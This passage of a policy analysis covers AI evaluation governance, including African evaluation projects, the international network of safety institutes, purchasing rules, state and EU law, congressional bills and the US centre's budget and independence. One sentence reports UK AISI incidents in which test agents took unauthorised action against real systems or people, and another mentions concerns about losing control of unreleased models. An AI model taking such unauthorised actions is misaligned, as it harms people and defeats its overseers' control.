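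The study searched more than 200 sources on African evaluation projects, examined 47 closely and kept 12. Three researchers classified each project separately and then resolved their disagreements. An African research community designed Uhura, a test in six African languages, but relied on free credits from OpenAI, so the study rated the project's independence as partial. Uganda's Sunbird AI paid for about 20 hours of processor time with a foundation grant and kept control of its speech-recognition study, which received a high rating for independence.

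Lack of computing power was not always the obstacle. One study led from Barcelona ran on a single consumer graphics card. Hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans for it but had no documented part in its design or analysis.

For the network's exercises, the researchers recorded what each of the ten members did.

| Documented role | Members |
|---|---|
| Led at least part of every exercise and ran models each time | Singapore, United Kingdom |
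| Led once and ran models once | Japan, United States |
| Never led, but ran models and designed new parts | Australia, France, South Korea |
| Ran models once, but neither led nor designed new parts | European Union |
| Designed new tasks once, with no record of running models | Kenya |
| Translated, marked and analysed, with no record of running models | Canada |

Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and wrote the marking rules. The members who knew Kiswahili best therefore had little control over how the AI judges worked, and the judges did worst in Kiswahili, Telugu and Hindi. Adan and colleagues conclude that taking part in an evaluation did not by itself give members authority over it.

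The study's conclusion follows partly from its definitions, as it acknowledges, because it counts the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. It also treats a foundation's grant as money the evaluator controls, although the foundation can decline to renew it. Canada's record looks much like Kenya's, so national wealth cannot explain everything, and either country may have chosen its role. The study relies on public documents, which may omit some of a member's work.

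Its recommendations would be useful even if the ratings were wrong. Each member would lead at least one group of tasks, have direct access to the models and keep the right to reuse the data it helped create. Kenya could then correct the Kiswahili judge and rerun the test without waiting for another exercise.

### Rules in countries without a leading developer

A country that can run its own tests may still lack the power to act on the results. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (August 2026) covers the European Union and 19 other jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models. Sixteen of the twenty have provisions in at least three of the four areas it examines: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting.

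Only 22 per cent of the provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions imposes a binding duty on model developers to evaluate, and almost none of the public bodies that evaluate AI can act on what they find. A count of provisions treats a minor guideline and a major statute alike, so it is a better measure of how common each approach is than of its effect. Kenya and Nigeria may soon be stricter, as the duties they are drafting for developers are among the most demanding in the sample.

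### Singapore, France and Australia

Singapore leaves more of the testing to private firms than the British and American institutes do. Its government supplies a free testing tool, Moonshot, and a "starter kit" for testing applications. In the kit, the government asks companies to choose measures that suit their business. For example, a company that uses AI to screen job applicants must decide whether it is worse to miss a good candidate or to let through an unqualified one.

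In February 2025 Singapore's media regulator and the AI Verify Foundation, which the regulator set up, began a pilot that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The organisations provided real applications and knowledge of what could go wrong in their fields, and the testers provided the methods. Suitable test data rarely existed beforehand. The pilot created work for private testers without a law requiring tests, but the organisations volunteered, and careless organisations may be less willing to let outsiders test their applications.

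France has instead brought together existing public bodies, including its national measurement laboratory, in one evaluation institute, INESIA. Australia drew on researchers at its national science agency for the second exercise (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). Both approaches save the cost of a new organisation, but the specialists also have other duties.

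### Specialise or keep a full set of skills?

The main argument for specialisation is cost. If a good test costs $2 million and ten countries each need the same four, building them separately costs $80 million and sharing them costs $8 million. Experts are also scarce, and some countries have natural advantages, such as fluent speakers of a language. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) advised the network to choose urgent work that suits the institutes' skills and benefits from collaboration.

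The danger of some tests is another reason to specialise. In July 2026 UK AISI disclosed 19 incidents, across ten test runs, in which agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. An institute with little experience of containing agents might do better to leave such tests to others. The policy researcher Anton Leicht goes further, arguing that countries without a leading developer should focus on how people use models, because these countries have little influence over how companies build them.

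However, a country that relies on another government's tests can lose them for political reasons. The United States took no part in the third exercise, and the reported White House order against publishing CAISSI's evaluations could have suddenly cut off partners that relied on them. American tests may also leave out languages, laws and products that matter in other countries.

Countries that share a test also share its faults. Suppose each test has a 10 per cent chance of a serious fault. If every country uses the same test, there is a 10 per cent chance that they are all wrong and have no second test to compare it with. With two independently built tests, the chance that both are faulty is 1 per cent, and a disagreement between them would often reveal a fault in one.

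Countries can get much of this protection without each building their own tests, because running a test usually costs far less than creating it. Ten attempts at the simulated network, with the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt that the institutes used for Kimi K3, would take at most a billion tokens, or $5,000 at an assumed $5 per million tokens. Most governments could afford this and a few staff who can interpret the results.

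Access to closed models is harder to share, because it depends on each developer's consent. The British and American institutes already have agreements with developers and could ask those developers to let a third member repeat a small part of each test. The third institute would need a connection to the same version of the model with the same settings, but not the model's parameters.

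## What gives voluntary standards force and what limits the national body

A developer can ignore a voluntary standard as freely as it can refuse to let another government test its model. If a committee publishes a rule that anyone who reports a benchmark score "shall" state how many tries the model had, the rule will bind only organisations that have chosen to follow the standard. Other organisations will need a reason to comply, which might come from a customer, a legislature, a court or an insurer.

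### Purchasing rules

A large buyer can make a standard a condition of sale. The US government already does something similar with a NIST guideline that catalogues security controls. Under a programme called FedRAMP, a cloud company that wants federal customers normally has to show that it meets a set of these controls. The catalogue is therefore more than advice for companies that choose to sell to the government.

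The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP and buys on behalf of other agencies, signed an agreement with CAISI in March 2026. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) explains that the agreement supports USAi, a platform on which agencies try out and adopt AI systems. CAISI will help GSA and the agencies test systems on the work their staff do. CAISI and GSA will also produce guidelines for assessing systems before adoption and tools for measuring their performance afterwards. According to MeriTalk's *GSA, NIST Launch AI Evaluation Standards Partnership*, CAISI will choose and interpret benchmarks and do some hands-on testing.

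NIST's announcement mentions no duty on suppliers. The rule on tries would bind them if GSA refused to list a model whose developer did not report the number of tries. That decision could affect many buyers. Bordoloi (2026) reported in *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* that more than 25 agencies were using GSA's USAi platform in June 2026 and that GSA planned to add 16 by the end of the year. The decision would not affect a developer that does no business with the government.

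Purchasing rules also need a method that works. GSA could easily check whether a developer had reported the number of tries. But it would struggle to enforce a rule that a model must be "safe against prompt injection", because red teamers have no agreed way to test that.

### State laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports as their common themes.

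California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they incorporate national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. A developer could explain that it does something else. But the law also penalises developers that break their own frameworks, by up to $1 million per violation, so the rule on tries is no longer voluntary for a developer that has written it into its framework.

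SB 53 can also give force to federal guidelines. California's Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal guidance document in place of the state's incident-reporting rules, if the document is at least as strict. The ten federal practices on AI incidents could gain legal effect this way, although the agencies behind them called them voluntary. Their reporting rules would first have to be as strict as California's, which normally allow 15 days to report an incident.

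New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's law starts at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028. If auditors have no agreed standard by then, they may do little more than check that a company kept its own promises, which would make the audit easiest to pass for the companies that promised least.

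Under Texas's AI law, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can defend itself by showing that it substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's AI 600-1 guideline or another recognised framework. Participants in NIST's 2024 red-teaming exercise found some of the guideline's risk categories too vague to apply, so a company and a prosecutor could both cite it and disagree about what it requires.

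Because the Texas law refers to the latest version of the guideline, NIST can change the defence by revising the guideline, without a vote in Texas. Such revisions can be political. NIST told its advisory committee that the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan called for the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the broader risk framework that AI 600-1 accompanies.

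### The European presumption

The European Union gives standards more legal weight. CEN or CENELEC adopts a standard that the European Commission has requested, and the Commission then publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, a company whose high-risk AI system follows the standard is presumed to meet the parts of the AI Act that the standard covers.

If the developer of a recruitment tool followed the standard, for example, a regulator who suspects that the tool is not accurate enough has to show that it breaks the law anyway. But a developer that used its own method has to prove that the method was good enough. The standard is still voluntary, but using another method costs more and is less certain, so most companies will probably follow the standard.

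This legal role also affects who may read the standards, which their publishers normally sell. In a 2024 case about toy safety, the EU's highest court ruled that such standards are part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in access to them.

General-purpose models come under different rules. Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the riskiest ones to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". But no standards for such evaluations existed when Paskov and colleagues proposed their European taskforce in 2024.

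Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice, published in July 2025, until a European standard replaces it and brings the full presumption of conformity. A developer that follows neither the code nor a standard has to satisfy the Commission in some other way. Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both still have to obey the Act.

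The Commission's AI Office can demand information from a developer, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can also require safety measures, take a model off the market or impose a fine. These powers give developers a reason to follow the code. NIST cannot penalise American developers for ignoring its guidelines, and it can offer no comparable reward for using them.

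### Courts and insurers

A court can take a standard into account even if no statute mentions it. In an American negligence case, the jury decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, and it may hear that the defendant ignored a recognised safety standard. Such evidence could weaken a developer's defence if it had published a ten-try score as a one-try score, a hospital had relied on that score, and a patient had come to harm.

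Following common practice is not a complete defence. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm. Neither had a working radio to receive the weather forecast, and few tug owners supplied one. The appeals court still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, a weak standard written by AI developers might not protect them in court. Judges have had little opportunity to decide what counts as reasonable care in testing an AI model, so it is uncertain how they would treat such a standard.

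Insurers can act without waiting for a court. In the 1890s, American fire insurers helped pay for the electrical testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, because faulty wiring was costing them money. An insurer could charge less to AI companies that follow a testing standard. If a company has a 2 per cent chance each year of a $5 million claim, the expected cost is $100,000 a year. If following the standard halves that chance, the insurer can offer an annual discount of up to $50,000, which would easily pay for recording the number of tries.

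The insurer first has to know that the standard halves the chance. To tell a 1 per cent risk from a 2 per cent risk, it would need a year of data on about 2,300 companies that follow the standard and as many that don't, by the same calculation used to size an uplift trial. Few insurers have nearly that much data on AI. Some may prefer not to cover the risk at all, and since January 2026 Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them clauses that exclude harm from generative AI.

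### Three proposals in Congress

Federal law could replace this patchwork, but none of the three main proposals in Congress had become law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ on who does the testing.

| Proposal | Who evaluates | Who sets the requirements | How the government can stop a model |
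|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards | It can block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The new regulator runs the evaluation regime | Developers need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The government | The Commerce Secretary can block release |

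King, who supports the FRONTIER Act, explains in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that the July version would let licensed organisations judge whether a developer's framework was adequate, instead of writing technical standards into the statute. This makes it easier to keep up with the technology, but two organisations could approve similar models after very different tests, so the bill would increase the need for consensus standards. The July version also required Congress's audit office to report every year on whether the licensed organisations were still independent of the developers, according to the commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

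The July text restricted what states could demand of developers (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The revised bill and the other two leave stronger state laws in place.

The SAFE AI Act would change CAISSI most. The centre could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. It now depends on invitations, but under the Act it would become a regulator with staff inside the companies. Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, argues in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that "No industry gets to police itself". Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, puts more weight on clear rules and an outside check of the companies' work.

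Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If the president signed it in February 2027, they would begin in August 2028, and a leading developer might have released nine more models by then. The current Congress ends on 3 January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce the bill in the next one, which Democrats will control.

For now, the White House relies on companies' promises. Six companies signed an accord with it in September and have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. Because the standards are internal, they may differ from company to company.

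### Money, staff and leadership

CAISSI would struggle to take on much more work with its present resources. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. If one specialist costs $250,000 a year including benefits and office space, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. Stein and colleagues thought a large country's institute might need hundreds of staff. At the same rate, 300 people would cost $75 million, close to the British budget.

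Wages for a 400-person uplift trial on the Active Site schedule would cost about $1.6 million, almost a sixth of CAISI's annual budget. The centre can borrow expertise through the taskforce it chairs on AI and national security, which includes the National Security Agency and the energy and homeland security departments. But the AI Action Plan names NIST in more than 25 of its recommendations, and the centre is responsible for many of them.

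Recruitment is difficult because salaries for most federal specialists stop at about $200,000, while leading AI companies have advertised research jobs at $300,000 or more, not counting shares. In March NIST asked its advisory committee how to hire talented AI researchers faster. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* recommends special hiring powers, competitive pay and steady funding. Without the hiring powers and competitive pay, more funding might go mostly to computers and contractors.

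The centre has also lacked steady leadership. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will lead the centre to soften or hide findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money, and both could happen.

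CAISI's legal position is also weak. A Commerce Secretary re-established it in its present form in 2025, and another could reorganise it again. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a House draft from June 2026 that would write the centre into law, with a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary. Such a law would make the centre harder to abolish, but would not protect a director whose findings displeased the secretary.

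The national body's access to unreleased models depends on agreements with the companies. These agreements also waive terms of service that would otherwise forbid testers to attack the models. *Washington just became AI's pre-deployment regulator*, a blog post by stephenvantran (2026), reports that OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements in May 2026 to fit the AI Action Plan. The terms can therefore change with the administration.

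### Why NIST did not publish the 2024 report

NIST never published the report on its 2024 red-teaming exercise, which ended in October, about three months before President Trump returned to office. Sources told Wired for an August 2025 investigation that NIST had held back this and several other AI documents for fear of clashing with the incoming administration. One source said that publishing had become very difficult even under President Biden.

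People involved in the exercise offered different explanations. One suspected that officials were backing away from subjects the new administration might associate with diversity policy. Others thought officials had become more interested in weapons risks or wanted better relations with technology companies. NIST and the Commerce Department did not comment.

The timing supports the first account, but most of the sources were anonymous and nobody has produced a written order. If the sources are right, NIST's managers censored the agency in advance. That is harder to prevent than an open instruction because it leaves no decision to challenge.

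Later events make a political explanation more plausible but do not prove it. In August 2026, according to the Associated Press, Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing reports on the safety of certain AI systems. The centre has still published assessments of Chinese models since then, so the missing reports are mainly about American ones.

### Should the same body measure and regulate?

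People who want NIST to stay out of regulation argue that companies will show a measurement agency things they would hide from a regulator. Aviation offers good evidence for this. In 1975 the US aviation regulator asked pilots to report their own mistakes, but many were reluctant because the regulator could also suspend their licences. NASA, which has no such power, took over collecting the reports the next year. It removes the names from them and has received more than two million.

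CAISSI's record also supports this. Five leading developers have agreed to give CAISSI early access, although no law required them to, and the centre shares results with them in confidence. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give it more money and support.

Supporters of stronger powers reply that companies may like the centre because it cannot stop them. But CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recalls that OpenAI openly favoured licensing powerful models in 2023, so its position is not simply opposition to regulation. A better argument for stronger powers is that NASA's reporting system for pilots works alongside a regulator that can punish them and is more lenient with those who have reported a mistake. Without the threat of punishment, pilots would have less reason to report.

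The main argument for giving the national body powers is that without them it learns only what companies choose to share. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups told Senate leaders in September that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They also accused developers of not being fully open about losing control of unreleased models. A separate bill would have CAISSI track how far AI systems improve themselves, and a co-sponsor said the bill would "give NIST the visibility it needs", according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

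The US road safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets binding standards, which shows that one agency can do both testing and standard-setting. But it can buy a car from a dealer without asking the manufacturer, whereas CAISSI cannot buy an unreleased model. The example is therefore better evidence for access that does not depend on the company than for combining the two roles.

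Mistakes are also harder to find when the same body sets a threshold and decides which models cross it. The director of the National Security Agency does both for the government's classified cyber benchmark. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert can catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, assess the models while the agencies keep the final decision. This would take longer, but those centres already have secure facilities and suitable staff.

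Governments can also use their powers unfairly. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which argues for compulsory vetting, criticizes the administration for restricting exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 but not OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had similar capabilities. The administration later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had made the model safe. If CAISSI had both tested the models and decided which to restrict, companies would have had reason to distrust its measurements as well.

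In building safety, NIST has access without the power to regulate, though the two sides often treat these as one power. Under a 2002 law, passed after the attacks on the World Trade Center, its teams can enter the site of a building collapse and subpoena witnesses and documents, but they cannot require anyone to change a building code. After NIST investigated the Trade Center towers, the organisation that writes model codes adopted several of NIST's recommendations, and cities and states could then make them law.

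A similar law for AI could let CAISSI demand a model, its test records and an explanation of an incident, while a separate regulator decided what the company had to do. Companies would still be more guarded than they are now, because the regulator could read the findings. Congress could ease this concern by limiting the use of the findings in lawsuits, as it did for buildings. It would also have to fund the work, because a centre with a budget for only 40 people could make little use of a right to inspect every leading developer.

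Another useful rule in the buildings law requires a team to publish its report within 90 days of finishing an investigation. If the same rule had covered NIST's red-teaming exercise, the report would have been due around the end of January 2025, whatever its managers expected the new administration to think of it.
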